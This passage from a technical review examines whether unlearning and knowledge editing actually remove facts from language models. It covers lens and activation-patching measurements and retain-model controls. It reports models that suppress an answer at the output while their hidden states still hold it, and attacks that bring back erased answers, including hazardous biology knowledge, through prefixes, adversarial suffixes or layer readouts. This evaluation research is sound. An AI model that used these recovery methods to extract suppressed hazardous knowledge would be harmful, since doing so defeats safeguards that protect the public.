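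Takashiro and colleagues measured the probabilities of "forgot" and of the correct answer at each layer, for the last five tokens of the prompt. When "Paris" was the marked word, the lens showed "Paris" at a token within the marker that closes the user's turn. "Forgot" appeared only in the final layer, at the end of that marker. Average probabilities over a set of questions about world facts showed a similar pattern.

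The prompt contains the word "Paris", but copying is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the lens also showed "Paris" when the marked word was "Japan". The answer showed most clearly just before the token from which the model replies, so a test that reads only the last prompt token could understate what the model holds.

Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget". Their other measure, the internal answer score, supports this less firmly. It counts the layers at which the correct answer ranks first:

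score = Σ over layers of 1 if the answer is at rank 1, and 0 otherwise

The reported scores run from 0.00 to 0.42, and the paper doesn't explain the scale. Llama 2 7B scored 0.14 on the world facts after training with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. If the score is the average number of layers where the correct answer ranked first, that happened at one layer for about one question in seven, which would be weak support for the claim. If it is the share of layers, the answer ranked first at four or five of the 32 layers, which would be reasonable support. Counting only first places also misses an answer that stays at rank 2 throughout, so the answer's rank at every layer would have been more informative.

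### How an old answer returns

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a model bring the old answer back when suppression fails, using edited versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but returns to the old one when other text comes first. In one case, they edited Llama 3 8B to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completed the plain prompt with Trump, but went back to Biden when the prompt followed the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

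Other prefixes repeated the old answer or gave a short encyclopaedia summary of it. With the summary as the prefix, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer again in 55% of cases after editing with ROME and in 73% after AlphaEdit, a newer editing method. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built their dataset from cases where the old answer had come back after at least one editing method.

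They then recorded how the old and new answers ranked in the whole vocabulary at every layer, reading at the last token of the subject's name. In the earlier layers, the old answer ranked below the new one even with the prefix present. This suggests that the prefix doesn't work by restoring the old fact where the model processes the subject. The evidence is limited, though, because the lens often shows little at a subject's name even in an ordinary model.

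Xie and colleagues instead measured probability at the last token of the prompt. They applied the lens to the input and output of each MLP and of each attention module's output matrix. The old answer was consistently less probable in the MLPs' outputs than in their inputs. For some attention modules in later layers, it was more probable in the output than in the input, and layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama 3 was a clear example.

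Xie and colleagues traced this effect to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Each head has its own part of the output matrix, so the lens can decode each head's contribution separately. They set to zero every head whose output gave the old answer a lens probability above 0.1. In the ROME-edited Llama 3, the old answer's final probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. These heads therefore help to bring the old answer back, but it keeps more than half of its probability without them.

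These heads might instead be copying words from earlier in the prompt. All three kinds of prefix contain the old answer, so a head that copies would also raise that answer's probability. Removing the head would then reduce reversion even if it stored nothing about the edited fact. The experiment shows which route the old answer takes, but it gives much weaker evidence about where the answer was stored.

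Xie and colleagues also applied the method to unlearning. They used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B forget 50 subjects from RWKU, training a separate model for each. They kept the questions the unlearned models refused, then searched automatically for a string of tokens that made the model answer when added to the end of the question. This left 50 questions about 26 subjects.

The relevant heads were again mostly in later layers, but their signals were weaker, so Xie and colleagues lowered the threshold for selecting a head from 0.1 to 0.02. They split each head's output matrix into separate directions and removed the 5% that contributed most to the old answer. This lowered the answer's final probability from 54% to 35%, and removing 10% lowered it to 29%. Copying is a less likely explanation here, because the added string need not contain the answer. But the results don't include a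 test of removing the same number of other directions, so some of the drop may come from general disruption. The sample also includes only questions where the search succeeded, and the readings don't show where the answer ranks when the model refuses.

### Similar outputs, different layers

Models trained by different methods can get nearly identical scores but give very different layer-by-layer readings. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared three altered versions of Zephyr-7B on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. One was trained with RMU and another with NPO plus a term to preserve other knowledge. The third, included as an example of ordinary safety training, was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer.

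They measured multiple-choice accuracy at every layer, taking the option letter with the highest logit as the answer.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Accuracy at the output | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |

All three altered models scored close to the guessing rate of 25% at the output. At its best layer, the DPO model still favoured the correct letter for 48.2% of the questions according to the paper's table, or 56% according to its text. Both figures are far above the model's output accuracy, which fits late suppression. The NPO model showed a smaller gap of the same kind. The RMU model's accuracy stayed near chance at every layer.

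Choosing the best of many layers raises all of these figures a little. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error on one accuracy figure is about 1.3 points, so RMU's gain of 1.9 points could easily come from that choice. The gains of 9 points for NPO and 20 for DPO are too large for it to explain.

In the original Zephyr, the lens could decode correct answers from about layer 19 onward. We can't learn much about what unlearning did from earlier layers, because the correct letter wasn't readable there even before unlearning. The RMU result also doesn't show where the correct letter, or the words of the answer, would rank in the whole vocabulary.

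### Weakening at all layers

In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report low readings from another method that acts on hidden states. FALCON changes only the layer where the hidden states for the forget set and the retain set share the least information, because changes there should do the least harm to other knowledge. Training then moves the forget-set states away from the original model's states and towards random directions that avoid the most prominent ones in the original.

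Hu and colleagues studied Yi-6B-Chat, a model that had been hard to unlearn. When they required RMU to preserve the model's general ability, the model still scored 50.8% on the WMDP biology questions. FALCON lowered the score from 65.4% to 27.7%. They then took lens readings by decoding the outputs of components such as the MLPs and attention modules. They compared these readings with the benchmark scores, so the measure was apparently multiple-choice accuracy. Across the layers, the readings stayed close to the unlearned model's score and far below the original's.

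The low readings are consistent with weakening throughout the model, but the full hidden state could still contain the answer even if no single component's output shows it. The readings also may not apply to a model unlearned in the standard way, because Hu and colleagues used a more thorough procedure for their tests of resistance to recovery, updating the model on each forget-set item individually.

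Most of the low readings come from methods that target intermediate layers. RMU and FALCON move the hidden states, and the entropy defence flattens what the lens decodes from them. DPO and the "dummy" edits target only the output and left many answers readable. NPO also targets the output, but its readings fall in between. The comparison is rough because the models, facts and measures differ, but it fits the methods' objectives, since only those that target intermediate layers have to change them. Such changes may hide a fact from the lens without removing it.

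### How the result depends on the layer changed

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* tests the role of depth more directly by applying RMU to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time. The model was first fine-tuned on school chemistry, history and law questions in seven languages. The forget set was the chemistry questions, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Unlearning used only English, Spanish and Portuguese, while the tests also covered German, French, Hindi and Italian. The study measured accuracy at the output and the lens probability of the correct answer at intermediate layers.

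Before unlearning, the model answered 86% of the English chemistry questions correctly. Changing layer 2 reduced this to 2%, but it also badly damaged the model in languages that unlearning had not used. Accuracy on history and law questions in German fell from 58% to 1%. The lens showed the same damage. The probability of the correct answer to these questions fell from 30.7% to 12.8% in German and from 30.1% to 3.5% in Hindi. An evaluator who looked only at chemistry would have seen weakening at all layers and might have mistaken it for successful forgetting.

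Changes at layers 9 and 16 were much more selective. They reduced accuracy on the chemistry questions to between 0% and 2% in every language, including the four that unlearning had not used. The lens probability of the correct chemistry answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5% in English, and similarly in Hindi. For history and law questions in Hindi, the probability hardly changed (29.6% against 30.1%). Those questions have the same format as the chemistry ones, so the model had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. This is good evidence of selective weakening, although an answer with a probability of 1.5% could still rank high.

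The model from before fine-tuning is a rough stand-in for one that never learned these answers. It scored 12% on the English chemistry questions, compared with 0% to 2% after unlearning at layers 9 and 16. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so format errors probably account for much of the low accuracy in both cases. But the lower score after unlearning suggests that the process not only removed the answers but also trained the model to avoid them or to reply in an unusable form.

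The study's method for choosing the best layer gave layer 9 of 32 in Llama 3.1, layer 5 of 30 in BLOOM, and layer 19 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Unlearning at layer 19 in Qwen was less complete, leaving an average accuracy of 16% on the chemistry questions.

### No change inside

When the same study applied RMU to layer 30 of Llama 3.1, English chemistry accuracy stayed at 86%, and the lens probability of the correct answer went from 29.39% to 29.42%. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge, and the last layers mainly turn it into words in a particular language.

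The accuracy is more informative than the lens readings, and it shows that unlearning failed. Changing layer 30 can't affect the hidden states at layers 1 to 29, so the lens readings there would have stayed the same even if unlearning had completely changed the output. If accuracy had fallen to 2% with the same lens readings, this would have been a clear case of a model whose hidden states kept the answer while its output changed.

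One experiment by Takashiro and colleagues comes closer to that case. Besides using LoRA, they trained a version of Llama 2 7B by updating only the last layer. It output "forgot" for 99% of the world-fact questions whose answer was the marked word, but answered only 5% of the other questions correctly. Its internal answer score was 0.00, which they interpret as a sign of aggressive forgetting.

A score of zero does not show that the earlier layers had lost the fact, because training only the last layer leaves their hidden states unchanged. If the unembedding was also unchanged, the lens would not have ranked the answer first at any of those layers before training either. If training changed the unembedding, the score may reflect a different decoder applied to the same states. Applying the lens to the original model, with the same prompts and decoder, would show which explanation is right.

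## Why an answer near the top may not be retained knowledge

If "Paris" ranks 12th at layer 20 of an unlearned model, the model may still hold the location of the Eiffel Tower, but the high rank may have other causes. "Paris" may be common enough to rank well after any text, or any large city may rank well after "is in the city of". The word may appear in the prompt, or the model may infer it from facts it wasn't meant to forget. A retain model would show the same effects, so comparing the two models is the best way to detect them. Without a retain model, each effect needs its own control.

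### Common tokens

Gupta and colleagues gave ordinary models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and used the tuned lens to find the top token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia. Those ten tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions, and later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Their explanation is that common words are the best guess when a layer has little information about the text.

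The plain logit lens did not show this pattern. Most of its top tokens in early layers were outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode those layers.

City names are rarely common enough for frequency to raise their rank much, but the first token of a longer name can be. " New" begins "New York" and many other phrases. In the GPT-2 replication of the J-lens, a version that kept only the largest entries of its matrix ranked just nine different tokens first across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. It still appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers.

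The control is to record the answer token's rank at each layer after each of a few hundred unrelated passages. If " Paris" typically ranks 15th at layer 20 after text about cooking, ranking 12th there after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is hardly evidence that the model still holds the fact.

### Any answer that fits

*Summing Up the Facts* traces how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend mainly to the words "is in the country of" and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. MLPs also raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation. A model that had lost every fact about the Colosseum could still have these components, so "Italy" would rise in the ranking along with "Spain" and "China". Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

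Ni and Zou's control, an unrelated entity of the same category, gives a rough idea of how much belonging to the right category improves a token's rank. In early tests on their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the control was among the top 100 tokens in 2% to 5% of readings. A random token would be there in at most 0.08% of readings, so the control appeared at least 25 times as often. Part of this increase comes from their scoring, which took the best rank among the words of a name.

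Testing whether Paris is the model's default city requires ranking " Paris" after prompts about other landmarks, because ranking other cities after the Eiffel Tower prompt can't reveal a default. Gupta and colleagues found a default of this kind when Pythia-6.9B labelled the sentiment of short texts as "positive" or "negative". Both labels moved near the top in the first half of the network, and "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, so in the middle layers it would often have ranked first even for a negative text.

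The correct answer can also rank high because the model links it to the subject in another way. *Summing Up the Facts* describes attention heads that raise "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", although the prompt asks for a country. Suppose unlearning removed the fact that a novelist was born in Lima, but the model still associates her with Lima because her novels are set there. To check for this, an evaluator can rank " Lima" after a prompt about another fact, such as which instrument she plays. If it ranks just as high there, the model still links her to the city but has not necessarily kept her birthplace.

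### Words copied from the prompt

Attention can carry a word from earlier in the prompt to the position where the evaluator reads. Ni and Zou measured how much a mention contributes by having another speaker remark that "some say" a wrong intermediate step is true. The model under test kept its own correct answer. The wrong step reached the top 100 more often than the control did, by 18 percentage points in the smaller Qwen model, 6 in the larger Qwen model and 1 in Gemma.

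Ni and Zou discounted one of their own confirmed predictions because the words in the prompt were enough to predict the result. The correct intermediate step was far more readable when the other speakers attacked the second half of an argument than when they attacked the first. But the speakers had stated the correct step when attacking the second half, and had replaced it with a wrong one when attacking the first.

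Worked examples, multiple-choice options and the subject's own name can all put the answer in the prompt. For example, "The University of Chicago is in the city of" already contains the answer, "Chicago".

The simplest control is to remove the word and repeat the reading. Ni and Zou's models could see their own earlier answers and might have recovered the intermediate step from them. Hiding that answer lowered the smaller Qwen model's reading by 44 points on questions where it gave in to the majority both with the answer visible and with it hidden. Across all the questions where it gave in with the answer hidden, the correct step's rate of reaching the top 100 was still 43 points higher than the control's. The visible answer accounted for only part of the original reading. If the evaluator can't remove the word, replacing it with " Rome" shows whether any city mentioned there would rise as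 much.

### Answers the model can work out

A model may no longer link Paris directly with being the capital of France, but still link Paris with the Élysée Palace and the palace with the French government. Wei, Niu and colleagues search unlearned models for chains like this. Starting from the subject, they use a public knowledge base to propose related facts and ask the model to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to whether each is true. They keep a fact if the model chooses "Yes" and the entropy of the three probabilities is at most 1 bit, the value for an even split between "Yes" and one other option. They found that the forgotten fact could be inferred even from related facts the model held with low confidence.

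A separate judge connects the facts in their test, so the results don't show that the unlearned model connects them within a single run. Ni and Zou's results make it plausible that it does, because their models worked out unstated intermediate steps from the question alone. "Paris" might therefore rise in the middle layers because the model first retrieved the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, and then the city the park is in.

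As with Mount Fuji's crater, this counts as retained knowledge only if a retain model could not make the same inference. If the forget set included the tower's link to the Champ de Mars, the retain model would lack that link, and a higher rank in the unlearned model would show that something had survived. Without a retain model for comparison, a high rank is ambiguous when the unlearned model contains such a chain.

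### How often a list of guesses succeeds by luck

The attacks by Patil and colleagues succeed if the answer is among 20 candidates. If all possible answers are equally likely and the candidates are all different, the chance of success by luck is

chance = number of candidates / number of possible answers

| What the layers encode | Possible answers | Chance with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer | 50,000 tokens | 0.04% |
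| "Some country" | 200 countries | 10% |
| "Some well-known country" | 40 countries | 50% |

After ROME edited GPT-J to output "dummy", the top-k attack recovered 37% of the answers. This is about 900 times the chance rate for random tokens, but lower than the rate for a model that retained only a tendency to name well-known countries. CounterFact covers many relations besides countries, so this comparison does not show that the 37% came from such a tendency.

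The assumptions behind the table can make its chance rates too high or too low. The top-k attack takes four tokens from each of five neighbouring layers. If the same four countries rank highest at all five, the list contains only four different guesses, and the chance of finding one answer among 40 is 10%. But if 20 countries account for 80% of the correct answers in a dataset, and those 20 fill the list after any prompt, the attack will succeed 80% of the time without any information about the subject.

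### The best of many layers

An evaluator who reports an answer's best rank over all layers gives luck many chances. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a randomly ranked token has a 0.2% chance of being in the top 100 at any one layer. With 32 independent layers, the chance that it gets there at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^32 ≈ 6.2%

Out of 100 erased facts, about six would therefore appear to survive. Taking the best result over five paraphrases as well would give 160 readings per fact. If those readings were also independent, an erased fact would have a 27% chance of appearing to survive.

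A model's layers tend to give related rankings. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned-lens map fitted to one layer usually works almost as well on the layers next to it. If all 32 layers gave the same ranking, the chance that a random token ranks near the top in at least one layer would be 0.2%, the same as for a single layer. If the layers were independent, it would be 6.2%. When neighbouring layers give similar ranks, the real figure lies between these two. It can't exceed 32 × 0.2% = 6.4% under any kind of dependence, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

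Correlation between layers also means that fewer randomly ranked answers reach the top 100, but the ones that reach it stay for several layers in a row. The average time there is 0.064 layers per answer, with or without correlation. An answer's presence in the top 100 for eight neighbouring layers is therefore much weaker evidence of retained knowledge than eight independent readings would be.

The assumption that ranks are random is the bigger problem. In Ni and Zou's early tests, an unrelated entity of the right category ranked in the top 100 in at least 2% of readings. With a 2% chance at each of 32 independent layers, it would have a 48% chance of reaching the top 100 at least once. Correlation between layers would reduce this figure, but there is no good way to calculate by how much.

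An evaluator can use a retain model to measure the chance rate instead of guessing it. The evaluator runs the retain model on the same prompts, takes each answer's best rank over the same layers and counts how many answers reach the top 100. If 15 of 100 answers rank that high in the retain model and 45 do in the unlearned model, the chance rate is about 15%. That figure already includes the effects of frequency, relation and correlated layers. Since a retain model is only one training run, a second one trained with a different random seed would show how much results can vary between models that lack the facts.

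Running many tests also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance, even when the evaluator has fixed the settings in advance. Ni and Zou accounted for this with a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They also resampled whole groups of questions that shared an intermediate step. Fourteen of their 15 planned tests remained statistically significant.

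### Readable does not mean used

An answer may have no effect on the output even when the unlearned model ranks it much higher than the retain model does. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on making interpretability methods usable by non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

Ni and Zou tested whether readable information was usable. They added the J-lens direction for the unstated step, such as Spain, to the hidden state to see whether the original answer, such as Madrid, returned as the top token in place of the majority's answer.

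| Direction added | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Qwen, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct intermediate step | 41% | 19% |
| Unrelated step of the same type | 8% | 9% |
| Random | 6% | 5% |

In Gemma, adding the correct step restored the answer in at most 4% of cases, no more often than adding an unrelated step did. The correct step was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model, so readability did not predict the effect of this intervention. The evidence is preliminary because Ni and Zou chose the intervention's strength after seeing the results, and changing one direction at one position may miss how Gemma uses the step.

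The experimenters also added the direction of the original answer, which restored that answer in 66% to 98% of cases across four models. This confirmed that the intervention worked, but it is not evidence that the models had kept the answer, because the experimenters had supplied it.

An evaluator may want to show that a lens reading of "Paris" at layer 20 affects an unlearned model's output. If it does, reducing the part of the layer's state that favours "Paris" should lower the answer's final log-probability more than equally large changes in random directions or in the direction of "Rome". The effect may be small because the model already suppresses the answer, so a better experiment would weaken the later component that appears to suppress it. If "Paris" then returns to the output, rising more than other cities do and more than it would in a retain model after a similar change, the later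 layers could probably use what the lens found.

Activation patching needs a further control, because a receiving model that already knows the fact may complete it without using the transferred state. *TULIP* points out this problem and therefore used a receiving model that had never learned the fact. That model's later layers turned the transferred state into the answer equally well.

Belrose and colleagues ran a more general check on a small Pythia model. They changed the parts of the hidden state that most affected a lens's prediction, then compared the change in that prediction with the change in the model's output. The two changes matched more closely in later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. A lens reading from an early layer is therefore a less reliable guide to how the model will use the hidden state.

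An answer can leak even if no later layer uses it, because Patil and colleagues' attacks need only read it from the hidden states, which anyone with the weights could do. A causal test is necessary to claim that a model still uses a fact internally or that particular layers suppress it. A clear difference from the retain model can be enough to claim that the fact is not erased.

### A gap specific to the subject

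These objections make a single rank hard to interpret, but comparing the unlearned model with a retain model addresses most of them. Frequency, relation and copying affect both models alike when they receive the same prompt. If the unlearned model ranks the answer much higher than the retain model does, and only for the true subject, those effects are unlikely to be the reason.

The authors in the following example are made up, as in TOFU, and so are the ranks. For each of five paraphrases, we take the best rank over layers 12 to 30, and each figure is the median of those five ranks.

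| Reading | Original model | Unlearned model | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Seoul" as Ji-Yeon Park's birthplace | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| " Lima" as Marta Lindqvist's birthplace | 1 | 400 | 9,000 |
| " Lima" as the birthplace of other authors with Swedish names | 8,500 | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Other cities as Marta Lindqvist's birthplace | 7,000 | 7,600 | 7,900 |

A rank of 8 for " Seoul" is weak evidence that the fact survived, since the retain model ranks it even higher, presumably because the author's name sounds Korean. A rank of 400 for " Lima" is stronger evidence, because the retain model ranks it at 9,000 and nothing about a Swedish name suggests Peru.

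Ranks differ by large factors, so it is easiest to compare their logarithms:

gap = log₁₀(retain model's rank) − log₁₀(unlearned model's rank)

For " Lima" and the true subject, the gap is 1.35, so the unlearned model's rank is 22.5 times better. The gap for the other authors is 0.04, so the unlearned model does not favour " Lima" for every author. The gap for other cities is 0.02, so the model does not favour every city for this author either. Subtracting the gap for the other authors leaves 1.31. For " Seoul", the gap is −0.12, which gives no sign that the fact survived.

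Dividing the gap by the gap between the retain model and the original model shows how much of the original advantage remains. For " Lima", this is 1.35 / 3.95, or about 34%. Lee and colleagues scale their patching score similarly, comparing each layer's loss of information with the loss that the retain model produces. The ratio would be unreliable for " Seoul" because the original and retain models rank it only five places apart, so this fact is a poor test of unlearning.

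The gap for " Lima" could still reflect less specific knowledge. If " Cusco" had risen as much as " Lima", the model might have kept only the fact that the author was born in Peru.

A large gap on one fact could also come from a chance difference between the two models, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison over many facts. Suppose the gap is larger for the true subject than for the replacements in 65 of 100 cases. If both results were equally likely, a count that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This calculation treats the facts as independent, so facts about the same author should count as one group. Even if every answer ranked in the hundreds or thousands, a result like this would be strong evidence that the model still held some of the information it was meant to forget.

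## Why an answer far down may not have been erased

If the unlearned model ranks "Paris" about as low as a retain model does at every layer, the fact may be gone, or the logit lens may be failing to detect it. The logit lens decodes every hidden state with the same fixed matrix, and unlearning may have changed the states so that this matrix no longer decodes them correctly. Comparison with a retain model helps less here than with false alarms, because the answer can have the same rank whether the fact is absent or incorrectly decoded.

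### Turned and shifted states

In the five-token toy model, the middle state for the Eiffel Tower prompt was (2, 0.5), and Paris ranked first. Suppose unlearning rotates that state a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The state becomes (−0.5, 2), the logit of Paris falls from 4 to −1, and Paris drops to 4th, behind "unknown", "the" and London. A quarter-turn clockwise restores the original state and puts Paris first again. A rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation undoes it.

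We need a second fact to show how this differs from erasure. Suppose the state for the Colosseum prompt is (1, −2), which ranks Rome first, and we apply the same change to both states.

| Change | Eiffel Tower state | Rank of Paris | Colosseum state | Rank of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0.5) | 1 | (1, −2) | 1 |
| Quarter-turn | (−0.5, 2) | 4 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Shift by (−2.5, 3) | (−0.5, 3.5) | 4 | (−1.5, 1) | 4 |
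| Same state for both | (−0.5, 2) | 4 | (−0.5, 2) | 5 |

Paris ranks 4th after each of the three changes. After the turn or the shift, the two prompts still have different states, and anyone who knows the change can reverse it. In the last row the states are identical, so no decoder could use them to determine which landmark the prompt named. The turn also creates a false alarm, since Paris now ranks first for the Colosseum prompt.

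An evaluator doesn't know the rotation in advance and can't just search for one that puts Paris first. Such a rotation exists for every state except (0, 0), so that search would "recover" the answer even from a model that had lost it. The evaluator has to work out the rotation from other facts. In two dimensions one fact is enough, because the Colosseum's states before and after determine the rotation. Reversing it for the tower puts Paris back at rank 1.

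Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so the evaluator would need many facts. One approach is to take half of the forget set and find the rotation Q that minimises

Σ ‖Q · h_unlearned(i) − h_original(i)‖²

over its prompts i, then rank the answers to the other half after applying Q. Fitting Q on ordinary text would miss the change that RMU makes, because RMU tries to leave the states for ordinary text where they were. The evaluator should also fit a rotation for the retain model, since Q may learn only that a city belongs at this point in the sentence.

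Reisizadeh and colleagues showed that a state can also hold a fact along a direction that the unembedding barely responds to. Suppose the toy states had a third coordinate that added equally to every token's logit. If unlearning moved the 2 in (2, 0.5, 0) to the third place, giving (0, 0.5, 2), Paris would again rank 4th. The third coordinate would still distinguish this state from others but would not affect any rank.

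### Patching a state into the original model

Activation patching replaces the fixed decoder with the original model's own later layers. Lee and colleagues turn it into a measure called the Unlearning Depth Score. They use teacher forcing, score only the words that state the fact, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model and record the log-probability s(t) of each answer token t, for T tokens in all.
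2. Run it again, but at layer l replace the hidden states at the positions that predict the answer with the retain model's. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and record the new log-probabilities s_retain(t, l). The average loss is

D_retain(l) = (1/T) · Σ [s(t) − s_retain(t, l)]

3. Do the same with the unlearned model's hidden states to get D_unlearned(l).
4. Divide the second loss by the first and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

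e(l) = clip(D_unlearned(l) / D_retain(l), 0, 1)

5. Average over layers, giving more weight to those where the retain model's states cost more:

score = Σ D_retain(l) · e(l) / Σ D_retain(l)

The sums in the last step include only layers where D_retain(l) is above 0.05. If the unlearned model's states reduce the answer's log-probability as much as the retain model's do, the ratio is 1 and the layer counts as erased. The ratio is 0 if they don't reduce it at all. A model's score is the average over all facts.

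The retain model's run deals with *TULIP*'s serious objection that a receiving model may already know the answer. The original model does know it. Its hidden states at other positions, such as "Tower", stay in place, and later attention layers can retrieve "Paris" from them. If that happens, the retain model's states will also do little harm, so the layer will fall below the threshold or get a small weight.

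Lee and colleagues checked the score on models trained without parts of the TOFU forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had never seen 10% of the set scored 0.153, and one that had never seen half of it scored 0.496. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar figures. So the score tracks how many facts are missing, at least in models that never learned them. Those models had not gone through unlearning, so the check gives little evidence about how the score behaves on turned or shifted states.

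Patching takes longer than reading the states through the lens, because it requires a separate run for each layer. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues needed 19 seconds for patching and 7 for the lens. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the times were 184 and 26 seconds.

### The "historical fiction" case

In the first section's example of a model trained to answer "I don't know", erasure scored 0.801 with the lens and 0.209 with patching. The prompt included the start of the reply, up to "predominantly writes in the genre of", and the answer was "historical fiction".

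The lens score uses the same steps as the patching score, except that Lee and colleagues pass each model's hidden states directly through the original model's final normalisation and unembedding, skipping the layers in between. The table shows the loss in log-probability relative to the original model. The model has 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15.

| Layer | Lens, retain model | Lens, unlearned model | Patching, retain model | Patching, unlearned model |
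|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.812 | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 2.062 | 0.838 | 0.088 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 2.465 | 1.299 | 0.299 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 1.713 | 0.436 |

At layer 13, patching in the retain model's states caused a drop of 1.299, and patching in the unlearned model's states caused a drop of 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The unlearned model's states therefore still held most of the information the original model needs. The lens gave the opposite result at the same layer, with a ratio well above 1, which the score caps at 1.

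That cut hides how far the unlearned model falls below a retain model, which never learned the answer. Through the lens, the unlearned model's states at layer 13 scored the answer much worse than the retain model's did. Forgetting alone should make the two models score it similarly, so a much lower score suggests that unlearning has displaced the states or suppressed the answer. Likewise, if a retain model ranks the answer at 900 and the unlearned model ranks it at 60,000, the evaluator should not count the difference as extra forgetting.

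Unlearning may have rotated or distorted the states, as Lee and colleagues propose, but another explanation needs no rotation. Training towards "I don't know" may have raised the logits of words that begin a refusal in the middle layers. That would lower the log-probability of "historical" without affecting its rank much, and the original model's later layers might then discount the refusal. The table contains only log-probabilities, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Ranks at the same layers would help, because the answer would still be near the top under the second explanation.

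The lens and patching give identical results at layer 15, the last layer, because only the normalisation and unembedding follow it. The loss there was only 0.436, so the answer's tokens were on average about 65% as probable as in the original model, compared with 18% for the retain model. The fact was therefore easy to recover once the prompt had supplied the start of the reply, and a test of answer probability would probably have found it too. The case shows that the lens can be misleading at middle layers, but it is weaker evidence that the lens would miss a fact altogether, since a full profile includes the last layer.

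### A comparison of 20 measures

A single example can't show how often the lens fails. Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures of unlearning, including patching, the lens, word overlap, answer probability and several membership inference attacks. They used the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the version of TOFU with 20 authors to forget.

The first test used 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. Faithfulness is the probability that a measure gives a higher knowledge score to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

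The second test concerns stability. They applied eight unlearning methods with various settings to make 150 unlearned models, then trained each for one pass over the forget set. If a measure changes by C_unlearned for the unlearned model and C_retain for the retain model after the same training, its stability under relearning is

R = 1 − |C_unlearned − C_retain| / (|C_unlearned| + |C_retain|)

R is 1 when the measure changes equally in both models. Lee and colleagues also measured stability when the weights are compressed to 4 bits.

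| Measure | Faithfulness | Stability under relearning | Stability under compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 0.971 | 0.900 | 0.968 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.812 | 0.959 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.234 | 0.996 |

When Lee and colleagues combined these results into an overall score, patching came first with 0.951 and the lens second with 0.902. The best test of the output was extraction strength, which came third with 0.875. It measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself from a given starting point.

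The difference in faithfulness between patching and the lens is small for a sample of 60 models. With 30 models in each group, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of 0.02 to 0.04 for each figure. More importantly, none of the models had undergone unlearning. The comparison shows that both measures can be used to determine whether a normally trained model knows the answers. The main reason for preferring patching concerns displaced states, which the comparison does not test.

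The relearning test does use unlearned models, but its results are harder to interpret. Truth Ratio scored 0.234 because brief training changed it very differently in the unlearned models and the retain model. Lee and colleagues regard this as a fault, since a good measure should detect remaining knowledge before relearning exposes it. That is a reasonable requirement for an audit, but a measure that never changed would also get a high R, so stability matters only if the measure is also faithful.

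Each measure was also tested on a different set of models. Lee and colleagues included a model in a measure's stability tests only if it retained at least 80% of its general ability and counted as unlearned by that measure.

The comparison is limited to one small model and one benchmark of fictional authors, and the investigators devised the patching score themselves. The lens score also differs from a rank profile because it uses log-probabilities, subtracts the retain model's loss, and combines the layers with weights. Without a retain model, or with ranks in place of log-probabilities, the lens could do better or worse than 0.927.

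Two other internal measures did much worse. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, had a faithfulness of 0.712. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among one model's hidden states with the pattern in another's, had a faithfulness of 0.648 and a relearning stability of 0.013. Unlearning can change that pattern without removing a fact, and even a short training run shifts it. A large difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states is therefore a reason to suspect the lens may misread them, but it isn't evidence that the fact is gone.

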